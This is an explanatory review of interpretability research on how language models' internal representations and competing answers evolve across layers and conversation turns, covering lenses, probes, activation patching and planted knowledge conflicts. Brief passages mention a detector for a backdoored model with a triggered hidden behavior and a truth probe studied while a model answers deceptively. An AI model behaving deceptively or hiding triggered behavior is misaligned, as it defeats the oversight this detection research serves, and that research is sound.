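# How internal beliefs and representations in language models change during a forward pass or generation

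## How a language model computes, and what counts as a belief

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into a prediction, and these normally stay the same while people use the model. Its activations are vectors of numbers that it computes afresh for every input. Researchers who record activations have found patterns that track whether a statement is true, which answer the model is about to give, or what language a passage is in. These patterns change from one layer of the network to the next, from word to word, and over the course of a conversation. Two patterns sometimes indicate different answers to the same question. Whether any of these patterns counts as a belief is disputed.

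### From prompt to answer

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) use the prompt "New Orleans is in" to explain how a language model computes. A good model continues this prompt with "Louisiana". The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. If every word is one token, this prompt has four. Each token gets a starting vector, called its embedding, and the four vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones. Then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small conventional neural network, transforms the vector at each position separately.

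Neither step overwrites what was there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the update as a sum. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector at one position after layer l is

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where aₗ is the contribution of attention and mₗ that of the MLP. The vector at the top of the stack is therefore the embedding plus everything that every layer added along the way. This running total is the residual stream. A late layer can still draw on something an early layer put there, and two contributions that favor different answers can sit in the same vector at once.

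Each layer has several attention heads. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with key vectors from that position and all earlier ones. The closer a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets. The head then adds a weighted mix of value vectors from those positions to the residual stream. The vector at "Orleans" can therefore take in information from "New", but not the other way around, and the vector at the final "in" can take in information from all four tokens.

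*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) describes how a fact reaches the end of a prompt like this one. Over the early layers, the vector at the subject (here the city's name) comes to encode many things related to that subject. The vector at the last position then acts as a query for the relation in the prompt, and attention carries the matching attribute to that position. When the researchers blocked the last position's attention to the subject, this transfer mostly stopped. It is less clear where the association itself is stored. These experiments traced many associations to the weights of the attention heads, whereas a common view places them in the MLPs.

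The final step uses only the top vector at the last position. The model multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard function (softmax) then turns the scores into probabilities, which completes one forward pass. "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "banana" a low one. To generate text, a program picks a token with a fairly high probability, adds it to the end of the prompt and runs the model again.

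### Layers, tokens and turns

Within one forward pass, a model's representations change from layer to layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes the residual stream as a shared memory that holds little more than the identity of the current token in the first layers and the information used to predict the next token in the last. In the example, the vector at "in" represents a preposition at first and a state by the end. Any weighing of one answer against another has to happen in the layers between.

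During generation, the model computes new vectors for each new token but does not revise the vectors at earlier positions. At each layer, the new vectors can draw on what the earlier positions held when they reached that same layer. A result that first appears at layer 30 of one position is therefore available to later positions only from layer 31 up. The only way to make it available to lower layers is to write it out as a token, which then enters the next pass as input. Written reasoning does this, and the Anthropic paper has some evidence that it matters. Its experiments suppressed the J-space, a small part of the activation that corresponds to words the model is disposed to produce. Performance on school math problems held up much better when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly.

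The text written so far can mislead later passes as well as help them. If the program happens to pick "Texas" after "New Orleans is in", that false sentence becomes part of the input to every later pass.

A model's representations can change from turn to turn in a conversation because the transcript so far is part of the input to each new reply. This is how an ordinary model keeps track of what a user said earlier. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that statements Google's Gemma 3 model represented as non-factual at the start could be represented as factual a few turns later, with no change to the weights. These changes don't outlast the conversation because, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, a standard model starts each new one in the same state.

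### Three kinds of conflict

The claim that a model holds several representations of one fact can mean quite different things.

A model's weights can themselves contain a contradiction. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) call this intra-memory conflict in *Where Knowledge Collides*. To produce it, they trained models on short biographies of 2,000 invented people. For half of those people, the training text included two versions that differed in a single detail, such as the person's university. The weights then support two answers to a prompt like "Niels Cavalli studies at University of", and nothing in the prompt favors either one.

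A conflict can also arise between stored knowledge and the prompt. Suppose a prompt opens with a news report that New Orleans now belongs to Texas. The weights favor "Louisiana" and the context favors "Texas". Pham and colleagues distinguish this context-memory conflict from intra-memory conflict, partly because context involves its own mechanisms, such as attention heads that continue patterns from earlier in the text. These mechanisms have nothing to copy when neither answer is in the prompt.

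A model may also carry one fact in separate forms for separate uses, without contradiction. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers gave one of Anthropic's Claude models a passage in Spanish that never named its language, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then answered French when asked to name the language, and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. Yet it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. Eight passages gave much the same result, so the continuation did not seem to depend on the part they had edited.

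The copies disagree here only because someone edited one and left the rest alone. Still, the result is a warning that a single copy may not contain everything the model represents about a subject. Barez and colleagues give the same warning about refusal. Researchers have found a direction in activation space that pushes a model toward or away from refusing requests, but there may be other representations of refusal that nobody has identified.

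### Tools for reading and changing activations

Researchers usually read activations with a probe, a small classifier that they train on activations with known labels. The probe's input is the activation, not the prompt. To train a truth probe, for instance, they use the activations for many true and false sentences. Most probes are linear, which means they compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation and compare it with a threshold. In a linear truth probe, the weights define a direction along which the activations for true and false sentences separate.

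A common measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed, which will matter for truth probes. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 detector for a model with a hidden behavior that is set off by a trigger in the prompt. Researchers built the detector from the average difference between activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" It identified the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99.

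Other tools change an activation and let the forward pass continue. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. If copying a vector from the run on "Paris is in" into the run on "New Orleans is in" changed the answer to "France", that vector would contain information the answer depends on. Steering adds a chosen vector v to the activation h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. Researchers often compute v as the difference between average activations under two conditions, such as refusing and complying. A successful steering experiment is evidence that a direction influences behavior, although adding v may also disturb other computations.

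### Why decodable information may go unused

A probe shows that information is present in an activation. It does not show that the rest of the model does anything with it.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested whether models use the information a probe can decode, on a task where the right answer is fully known. They trained tiny models to close nested brackets in the correct order. A probe could read the nesting depth from the residual stream, but deleting the directions the probe relied on did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by 1.4. Further tests suggested that the depth information helps to set up the link between matching brackets,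 so it is probably not entirely unused. The models had only two layers with one attention head each, so these numbers may not carry over to large models.

The same gap appears, less clearly, for truth. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe for Google's Gemma-2-9B model while the model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation into many separate features, and ranked the features by how closely they align with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing an equal number that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped about 6%, compared with about 1% for random features, so these features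 have a weak effect on the answer. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the difference between the first two groups shrank to roughly 12% against 8.5%.

Probes can also miss information that a model uses, so a failed probe is poor evidence that the model lacks a representation. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in image models that count objects, patching certain middle-layer activations changed the count even though probes could recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well, but patching had no effect.

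### When a representation counts as a belief

Researchers in this area often use "belief" loosely to mean an internal state that represents a claim about the world and affects what the model does. Herrmann and Levinstein set four stricter criteria, each of which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

Accuracy requires the readout to be right about settled facts the model should know, such as that Paris is the capital of France. A probe can meet this requirement on plain sentences and fail it on negated ones. In earlier work, the two philosophers tested truth probes that did well on plain sentences. When they added negated ones such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

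Coherence requires the readouts to be consistent with one another. A method that works for "Paris is in France" and for "Proust was a French author" should also work for the two joined by "and", in either order. Uniformity requires one representation to work across subjects. A direction would not qualify if it separated true from false claims about the sizes of numbers but failed on the locations of cities. Use requires the model to rely on the representation when it answers. It would be evidence of use if a researcher pushed the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood and the model then recommended taking a newspaper out into the rain.

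No single criterion is enough, because other properties are correlated with truth. True sentences in a test set also tend to be easy to verify online and believed by most Westerners. A probe that tracked popular opinion could therefore score well on accuracy and fairly well on coherence. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) have since tested all four criteria on language models in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* and found only moderate coherence.

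Uniformity is the criterion most relevant to rival representations. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that a model might track truth with different mechanisms for different subjects. Such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation would hold them all. They saw weak evidence for this in 2023 experiments by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, where the truth direction for positive statements about cities seemed to differ from the one for negated statements.

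All four criteria apply to a model at one moment. The standard Bayesian rule for change over time is that someone who learns a fact E should then be as confident in each claim as they previously were on the supposition that E was true. Herrmann and Levinstein do not require language models to follow this rule, though they suggest that some beliefs should perhaps survive new information within a conversation. People have core beliefs that usually resist debunking. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) ask whether language models have anything comparable.

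Lampinen and colleagues doubt that "belief" is the right word for much of what changes. They favor a view that one of them, Murray Shanahan, had developed earlier with others, in which a language model plays roles and its representations change to suit the role the conversation calls for. On this view, the model need not have a single underlying belief. Their best evidence is a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one insisting that it is conscious and the other denying it. As the model took each part in turn, its representation of which answers were factual switched back and forth. Updating on evidence explains this poorly, because a believer who heard both sides would not be expected to change their mind every time the speaker changed. The role-play view has a limit too, because in their tests of longer conversations, the representations of general questions, such as whether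 sound travels through a vacuum, changed little.

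## Reading intermediate layers as predictions

A language model converts activations into a prediction only after its final layer. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same conversion to an earlier layer to show what the model would predict from there. It is a simple way to follow competing answers through a single forward pass, and it has led to several reports of models that seem to reach the right answer in their middle layers and then give a wrong one.

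### The logit lens

The logit lens takes the vector hₗ from an earlier layer l and puts it through the model's usual output step, the unembedding matrix W_U and softmax:

pₗ = softmax(W_U norm(hₗ))

Here "norm" is a rescaling the model applies before the unembedding matrix, and logits are the scores that go into softmax. The method needs no training, and at the last layer it reproduces the model's real output.

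Suppose a model has three layers and only two possible answers, "Paris" and "Rome". The lens might give these values:

| Layer | Logit for "Paris" | Logit for "Rome" | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.18 |

The model answers "Rome", although at layer 2 the lens favored "Paris" by more than four to one.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If the logit for "Paris" had stayed at 2 and the one for "Rome" had risen to 3.5, the probability of "Paris" would still have ended at 0.18. So a researcher can't tell from a falling probability whether the later layers lowered the logit for "Paris" or only raised the one for "Rome".

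Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can measure how much each component contributes directly to the logits. Direct logit attribution does this by applying the output step to what one component added instead of to the whole vector. In the example, layer 3 lowered the logit for "Paris" by 1 and raised the logit for "Rome" by 2. In a real model, the contributions add up to the final logits only if the researcher holds the final rescaling fixed.

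### The tuned lens and the J-lens

The logit lens assumes that a middle layer represents a word along the same direction as the final layer. The method works fairly well in late layers, but in early layers the top-ranked tokens are often gibberish.

The tuned lens tries to correct the mismatch by learning a translation for each layer. Barez and colleagues give it as

pₗ = softmax(W_U(Aₗhₗ + bₗ))

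where the matrix Aₗ and the offset bₗ come from training. The training minimizes the average KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between pₗ and the model's final output.

The J-lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, uses no such target. It starts from a question about cause and effect: if one number in the activation at layer l and position t changes slightly, how much does each number in the top-layer vectors change, at that position and at all later ones? A matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, holds the answers. The researchers averaged it over positions and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text:

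Jₗ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,ₜ], with t′ ≥ t

lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U norm(Jₗhₗ))

If Jₗ were the identity matrix, this would be the same as the logit lens. The average includes later positions, so a word can score high because the activation makes the model more likely to say it at some point, even if another word comes next.

The J-lens researchers say that the tuned lens "skips ahead" to the output. In one of their examples, the model has to identify the planet Mars to reach the answer "red". From lower to upper layers, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers and fragments such as "vah" in lower ones. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the model's depth onward, with "Mars" only at lower ranks. It skips ahead because it is trained to match the final output. An early activation may contain enough information to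 guess what kind of token is coming, and the lens can then match the output well by predicting the most likely token of that kind. In roughly the first third of the model, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the offset bₗ, which is the same for every input.

The researchers also compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with known but unspoken intermediate steps. The J-lens recovered those steps most reliably on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing where the next token was only a period or a line break. These tests suit the J-lens because its developers designed them around unspoken steps. The tuned lens predicted the model's next token best at every depth, which is the task it was trained for, and the J-lens did worst. The tuned lens may therefore be preferable for finding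 when the final answer becomes predictable. It is less suited to finding answers that the model represented and later dropped, because its training tends to hide them.

### Steps and rivals

A change in the top token can reflect the next step of a calculation rather than a switch between competing answers. In the J-lens paper, Claude Opus 4.5 received the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" and correctly answered 49, which requires computing 4 + 17 = 21, then 21 × 2 = 42, then 42 + 7 = 49. None of the three results appeared in the J-lens readout in the first third of the model. All three then rose in rank together, possibly because the lens was picking up numbers in general. They separated at about 71% of the model's depth. First 21 reached the top, 42 followed about eight percentage points later, and 49 got there only in the final layers. The researchers report that activation patching confirmed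 this order, with each value affecting the final answer at about the depth where the lens showed it.

The model needed 21 and 42 to compute 49, but someone who saw only the top tokens might conclude that it had revised its answer from 21 to 42 to 49. The arithmetic makes the intermediate steps obvious here, but in most prompts nobody knows them in advance.

A readout can also be about something other than the text the model is writing. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the J-lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers it switched to "edly", the rest of the word. "Seven" and "edly" belonged to different tasks, so the switch was not a change in the model's answer to a factual question.

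The same researchers tested two readings that really are incompatible by blending the embeddings of two country names and putting the result into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". They then measured how close the activation at that position was to what each country alone would have produced, which requires no lens. In early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the depth, it was close to that of one country or the other. This was true of individual prompts even with the most ambiguous blends, although which country it was varied from sentence to sentence.

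No ordinary text contains half of one country and half of another, so it is hard to say how often this happens in practice. The experiment also tests what a word refers to, not which claim is true. Still, it shows that a model can resolve some conflicts well before its last layers. When a misleading prompt competes with a correct answer, the conflict seems to last longer.

### False examples

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models wrongly labeled examples and asked them to label one more item. In a toy version, the prompt labels tomato, garlic and kale as "sport" and the model has to label "beet". The errors were consistent within each prompt, so every vegetable received the same wrong label. The main experiments used 14 standard text-classification tasks and 11 models that are now old.

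GPT-J was 28 percentage points less accurate when given 40 false examples than when given 40 true ones. The logit lens showed that accuracy was similar with true and false examples in the early layers, then split at what the researchers call a critical layer. In GPT-J, this split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two of the tasks. After that, accuracy kept rising with true examples but fell with false ones. On all but one task, reading GPT-J's answer after layer 16 gave better results than running the whole model.

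The researchers then deleted parts of the later layers by setting their output to zero. The table gives average accuracy with false examples, in percent:

| Model | Full model | No late attention heads | No late MLPs | No late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 44.6 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 47.7 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 46.1 |

In GPT-J, removing just the late attention heads helped as much as removing the late layers entirely, while removing just the late MLPs had almost no effect. This suggests that the late attention heads cause the error. The standard errors are about 1.5 points, so the table shows no clear effect of any deletion in GPT-NeoX.

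Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect in GPT-J to what they call false induction heads. When the model has to label "beet", such a head attends to the labels after earlier vegetables and makes those labels more likely. The researchers deleted the five heads that did this most strongly on the toy task by setting their outputs to zero. This closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between true and false examples, averaged over the 14 real tasks, and barely reduced accuracy when the examples were correct. Deleting five random heads barely narrowed the gap. The five heads were chosen on one task but mattered on others, so they probably do something fairly general. More than half of the gap remained. The researchers may have missed other components, and setting a head's output to zero can itself disturb the model.

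The correct answers in the middle layers seem to depend on what the label words ordinarily mean, before the examples have had their full effect. The researchers tested whether the words matter on one sentiment task by replacing "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B". Despite the false examples, the middle layers did better than chance with the real words, but not with the letters. This is evidence against one possible explanation, that the model learns a new code in which "positive" means negative, because in that case the choice of words should not matter.

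### Examples that all share one label

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, studied prompts in which all eight examples have the label "cat" and the next item describes a dog (for example, "barks, fetches sticks"). Control prompts had a balanced mix of labels. On the all-"cat" prompts, six models with 0.8 to 8 billion weights chose "dog" over "cat" at most 12% of the time.

Liu applied the logit lens to Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. At layers 9 to 11, "dog" scored above "cat" for nearly 100% of the items, both with the misleading examples and in the control. This share then fell to 0% by layer 14 with the misleading examples and ended at 49% in the control. Liu concludes that the model computes the correct answer and then overrides it.

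The 100% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the right answer to every item measured was "dog". The lens would give the same result if the middle layers favored "dog" for any animal. The control adds to the doubt, because "dog" lost about half of its wins there too, even without misleading labels. Liu also ran the test in reverse, with "dog" labels and cat descriptions, and found the same collapse in the final answers. A lens readout for the cat descriptions would show whether the middle layers could tell the animals apart.

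The patching experiments don't depend on the lens. In a second model, Pythia-1B, Liu copied the attention output of three layers from the control run into the run with misleading examples. The probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the control's 0.443. The choice of layers mattered, since possible sets of three closed only 18% of the gap between the two runs on average. In Llama the effect was more spread out, and the best five layers together closed 89% of the gap. Two of these were layers 9 and 10, where the lens had scored both conditions near 100%. The misleading examples were probably already affecting the activations there in a way that comparing "dog" with "cat" did not detect.

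Deleting heads had a different effect in Pythia-1B than in GPT-J. Liu removed the heads that contributed most directly to the wrong answer, but the probability of "dog" stayed near zero and performance on the control prompts got worse. So good activations in a few heads are enough to restore the answer, but the examples also mislead the model through other routes.

Copying a single wrong label can't be the whole explanation either. In another experiment, the examples used a mix of five nonsense labels, such as "foo" and "vex". Four models put 42% to 67% of the probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu takes this to mean a model treats the labels it has seen as the complete list of allowed answers.

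Liu also argues that the results rule out the model weighing evidence in a Bayesian way, because no such process would compute the right answer and then discard it. This doesn't follow from the layer readout, because a calculation can pass through an intermediate result on the way to a different final one, as in the arithmetic example with 21 and 42. A model might first work out which animal fits the description and then combine that with evidence from the examples about the task. The nonsense labels support Liu's argument better, since it is hard to think of a sensible task they would be evidence for.

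### When the user asks for an override

It can be correct for late layers to reverse an earlier answer. If a user asks for the capital of France but forbids the word "Paris", the model has to avoid an answer it would otherwise give with near certainty. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,500 prompts of this kind, each with one obvious single-word answer. When that word had a probability of at least 0.8 without the ban, the model still used it in 44% of answers sampled with the ban.

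The model has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. In the logit lens, the forbidden word's probability stayed near zero until layer 21 and rose only after that. For the prompts with the most obvious answers, the word's final probability without the ban was 0.93 in the cases where the model obeyed the ban and 0.94 in those where it failed. With the ban, the probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell to 0.22 when the model obeyed, but kept rising to 0.86 when it failed. Some difference was inevitable because Rana sorted the cases by whether the model's most likely answer contained the word, but the logit lens also shows that the difference appeared late in the forward pass.

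Direct logit attribution shows that the last layer's MLP added 9.7 to the forbidden word's logit in the successes and 12.4 in the failures, while its attention subtracted 1.2 and 0.8. So the last layer raised the forbidden word's logit overall, even in the successes. The word's probability presumably fell there because other words' logits rose more, as the logit for "Rome" did in the toy example.

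For the patching test, Rana ran each prompt with the ban but replaced the vector at the answer position with the vector from a run without the ban. Replacing it in layers 0 to 17 changed the forbidden word's probability by less than 0.01. Replacing it after layer 27 raised the probability by 0.38 in the successes. This increase, which Rana counts as causal evidence, was inevitable because only the output step follows layer 27, so replacing the whole vector there also replaces the prediction.

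At layers 24 and 25, the same replacement raised the forbidden word's probability by no more than 0.07 in the successes. The last two layers could still read the ban from earlier positions in the prompt and apply it again. In the failures, the replacement lowered the probability by about 0.15, apparently because the ban had made the word more active in some of these cases. Across all prompts, naming the word raised its probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes.

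Rana also found that the forbidden word got more attention than "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this difference in attention doesn't seem to explain why the model fails.

### Counting letters

Language models with a few billion parameters often can't count how many times a letter appears in a word. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) gave models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is". The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would score 33%, and most models did little better. Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1, while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly across the three numbers.

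Here, the evidence that the model represents the correct answer internally comes from probes rather than from the top token in the lens. At the last token of the word, linear probes recovered the count with more than 80% accuracy in most layers, even for words that were not in their training data. They succeeded whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was lower at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, so some of the information seems to get lost between the two positions.

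The researchers also used the logit lens to argue that late layers suppress the correct count. In cases where the model answered wrongly, they tracked the probability of its answer minus the probability of the right one. In Qwen2.5-3B, attention in the final layer widened this gap by about 9 percentage points and the final MLP by another 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the late widening, about 7.5 points, came from the final MLP. Larger models and versions trained to follow instructions showed a similar pattern.

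"Suppression" may be too strong a word for this. The researchers selected cases the model got wrong, so the gap has to be positive at the end. If the lens gives both numbers almost no probability in the early layers, the gap has to widen somewhere. A late MLP that promotes "1" after every prompt would produce the same curve without specifically suppressing the correct count. Qwen nearly always answers 1, which fits this reading well.

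Interventions don't settle whether the models suppress a correct answer. Datta and colleagues patched activations between prompts with different words or letters and found one late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B that consistently made the correct answer less likely, by 10% to 15% on their scale. They acknowledge that patching isolates suppression less precisely than the lens does. Their main experiments do not include the most direct test, which is to remove the final MLP's push toward the usual answer and check whether the model then gives the correct count. The probes are good evidence that the models represent letter counts, but the evidence that they have a correct answer ready at the point of prediction and then suppress it is much weaker.

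### What a readout leaves open

Halawi and colleagues argue that the logit lens is more meaningful than a probe. A probe can use any direction that separates right answers from wrong ones, while the lens uses the directions that determine the model's output. This is an advantage near the final layers, but when the lens is applied to earlier layers, later ones may still rotate or cancel those directions before the output step. Barez and colleagues conclude that tokens decoded by the logit lens represent, at most, information that a researcher can recover from the activation. The J-lens more plausibly measures effects, but it averages them over many texts, so the effect in a particular prompt may differ.

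Some readouts are artifacts. The first version of Rana's paper applied the final rescaling twice at the last layer, which distorted the lens there. The corrected version checks for every prompt that the last-layer readout equals the model's real output. This check doesn't work in the middle layers because the model makes no prediction there to compare with. An empty readout is also ambiguous. The J-lens shows little of interest in the first third of a model, and its developers don't know whether those layers lack content that the model could put into words or the lens fails to read it.

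The tokens in a readout also don't show what the model is claiming. As the J-lens paper points out, a readout containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates the three. "Paris" in a middle layer could be the answer, a wrong answer that the model is about to reject, or a word it has to avoid. In one of the paper's experiments, the J-lens direction for "France" helped the model avoid the word in earlier layers and say it in later ones. The prompts described a country without naming it, for instance through croissants and the Louvre, and the model had to name either that country or a different one. Deleting the "France" direction in the earlier of the useful layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it wrongly say "France" about five times as often when the task was to name another country. Deleting the same direction in later layers made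 "France" less likely in both tasks.

Finally, a word can appear in the readout without playing a part in the task. In the experiment with the Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about as often when Claude only had to continue the text as when it had to name the language, but swapping "Spanish" for "French" did not affect the continuation. Claude can also use information that does not appear in the readout. It can continue a text with a fixed line width and break the lines in roughly the right place, which requires some record of how long each line is. No numbers appeared in the J-lens while it did this, but they did appear when the researchers asked for the length of a line.

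## Planting a conflict in the weights or in the prompt

Layer readouts are hard to interpret when nobody knows which competing answers a model holds. Researchers can avoid this problem by creating the conflict themselves, either by training a model on two contradictory versions of a fact or by writing a prompt that contradicts what the model learned in training. They then know both answers in advance and can compare the results with a control that contains no conflict.

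### Contradictory biographies

Pham and colleagues made two copies of each of four models: GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.2-1B, OPT-2.7B and Qwen3-4B. They trained the clean copy only on the original biographies of the 2,000 invented people, and the conflicted copy also on altered versions that gave half of those people a different university or employer. For example, Niels Cavalli attended the University of Ukopnwm in the original biography and the University of Ohfgrgr in the altered one. The invented names all start with different tokens, so a name's first token is enough to show which answer a model ranks higher.

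The conflicted copies learned both versions. In GPT-2 XL, the original answer had an average probability of 0.43 and the altered one 0.41, while the clean copy gave the original 0.66. The wording of the prompt often determined which answer ranked first. Across five phrasings, each answer ranked first at least once for 49% of the people in GPT-2 XL and for 65% to 69% in the other models.

To find where the two answers start to compete, the researchers applied the logit lens at every layer and measured the entropy of the prediction:

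H = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and 1 when two tokens have half each. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers numbered 0 to 47, entropy fell together in both copies until layer 40. After that, it kept falling toward 0 in the clean copy but rose toward 1 in the conflicted one. The other three models showed a similar pattern near the end of the network.

Pham and colleagues conclude that the model settles on a prediction early and that the conflicting knowledge has an effect only in the final layers. Entropy can't establish this, because it measures how concentrated a prediction is, not which token is most likely. Their patching results for GPT-2 XL also suggest that the knowledge has an effect earlier. They copied the attention output of a single layer from a prompt about someone else whose university matched the original answer. Before patching, the original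 answer led the altered one by 0.017 on average. Patching layer 44 had the largest effect, raising the lead to 0.073, but patching layer 38 raised it to 0.053. So attention was bringing in information about the answer before the entropy curves separated.

### Patching from a clean twin

The clean copy is a better source for patching than a prompt about a different person, which also brings in whatever else the model associates with that person. In cross-model activation patching, the researchers gave both copies the same prompt and copied activations at the prompt's last position from the clean copy into the conflicted one. They used only cases where the conflicted copy gave the altered answer, and counted how often patching changed the answer to the original one.

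This works only if the two copies represent things in much the same way. For people without a conflict, the copies agreed on the most likely token every time in three of the models but only 86% of the time in GPT-2 XL, so the results for GPT-2 XL are less reliable.

The table gives the percentage of answers that flipped. "Best layer" means the attention output of the most effective layer, and "30 heads" means attention heads drawn from any layer.

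| Model | Invented people, best layer | Invented people, 30 heads | Real entities, best layer | Real entities, 30 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4 | 68.1 | 14.1 | 47.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.9 | 80.5 | 42.5 | 52.6 |
| OPT-2.7B | 66.5 | 97.8 | 30.3 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6 | 92.1 | 27.4 | 35.4 |

In every model, patching 30 heads worked better than patching a whole layer, even though a layer has about as many heads (25 or 32). This doesn't show that heads are the better unit to patch, because the researchers picked the heads for each prompt by how much they contributed to the altered answer, and could take them from several layers. When they patched only the five strongest heads within a single layer, the best flip rates fell to between 11% and 49%, below those for the whole layer. The information seems to be spread over many heads in several late layers.

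Flip rates were lower for real entities. The facts about them came from the DynamicQA dataset, and the researchers planted conflicts in the same way, by training the models on both a fact and a false alternative. Unlike the invented people, many of these entities had probably appeared in the models' earlier training data. The researchers also found fewer heads that supported only one of the two answers. In OPT-2.7B, the average was 7 of the 30 heads, compared with 14 for invented people. Replacing a head's output is a less precise way to remove one answer if that head supports both.

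Pham and colleagues also looked for heads that resolve conflicts in general. They took the heads that were among the top contributors in at least half of the cases and patched only those. GPT-2 XL had five such heads, and patching them flipped 4.7% of the answers about invented people. Llama-3.2-1B had 27, and patching them flipped 46.9%. For real entities, the figure was at most 29.3% in any model. The researchers suggest that separate circuits retrieve the two facts and the stronger signal determines the answer, with no component dedicated to resolving the conflict. Amplifying one signal, by multiplying the output of the heads that favored the original answer by five, flipped 84% to 99% of the answers about invented people.

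This is only weak evidence that no general mechanism exists. The researchers describe their search as coarse, and they did not patch the MLPs. The Llama result also suggests that many heads contribute across different conflicts, although these heads may just help produce any answer.

### Recalling a fact or copying a false one

When the prompt contradicts stored knowledge, the model can copy one of the competing answers from the prompt. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Competition of Mechanisms*, using GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, and the larger Pythia-6.9B. A typical prompt was "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They used 10,000 facts that the models completed correctly without the false sentence. When the false sentence was included, GPT-2 small gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 96% of cases.

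In the early layers, measured with the logit lens, the logit for "Apple" was highest at the subject, "iPhone", and the logit for "Google" was highest at the word "Google" itself. Later layers moved both answers to the last position, where their logits rose steadily. After the fifth layer, the logit for the copied answer, "Google", was clearly higher, and the gap then grew, mostly through attention.

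Two late heads accounted for about 70% of the opposition to the copied answer. They attended to "Google" and lowered its logit rather than promoting "Apple". Multiplying these heads' attention to "Google" by five raised the share of factual answers from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised it from 30% to 50%.

A model can therefore produce the correct answer without representing the stored fact more strongly, because weakening the competing answer is enough. However, because the prompt in this example uses the word "Redefine", a model that answers "Google" may be following an instruction to accept a new definition rather than being misled about who developed the iPhone.

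### Conflicting pieces of evidence

A prompt can also contradict itself. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 5,781 such conflicts. Some come from misinformation, faulty inference or facts that changed. Others involve differences of perspective, different levels of detail, or two entities with the same name.

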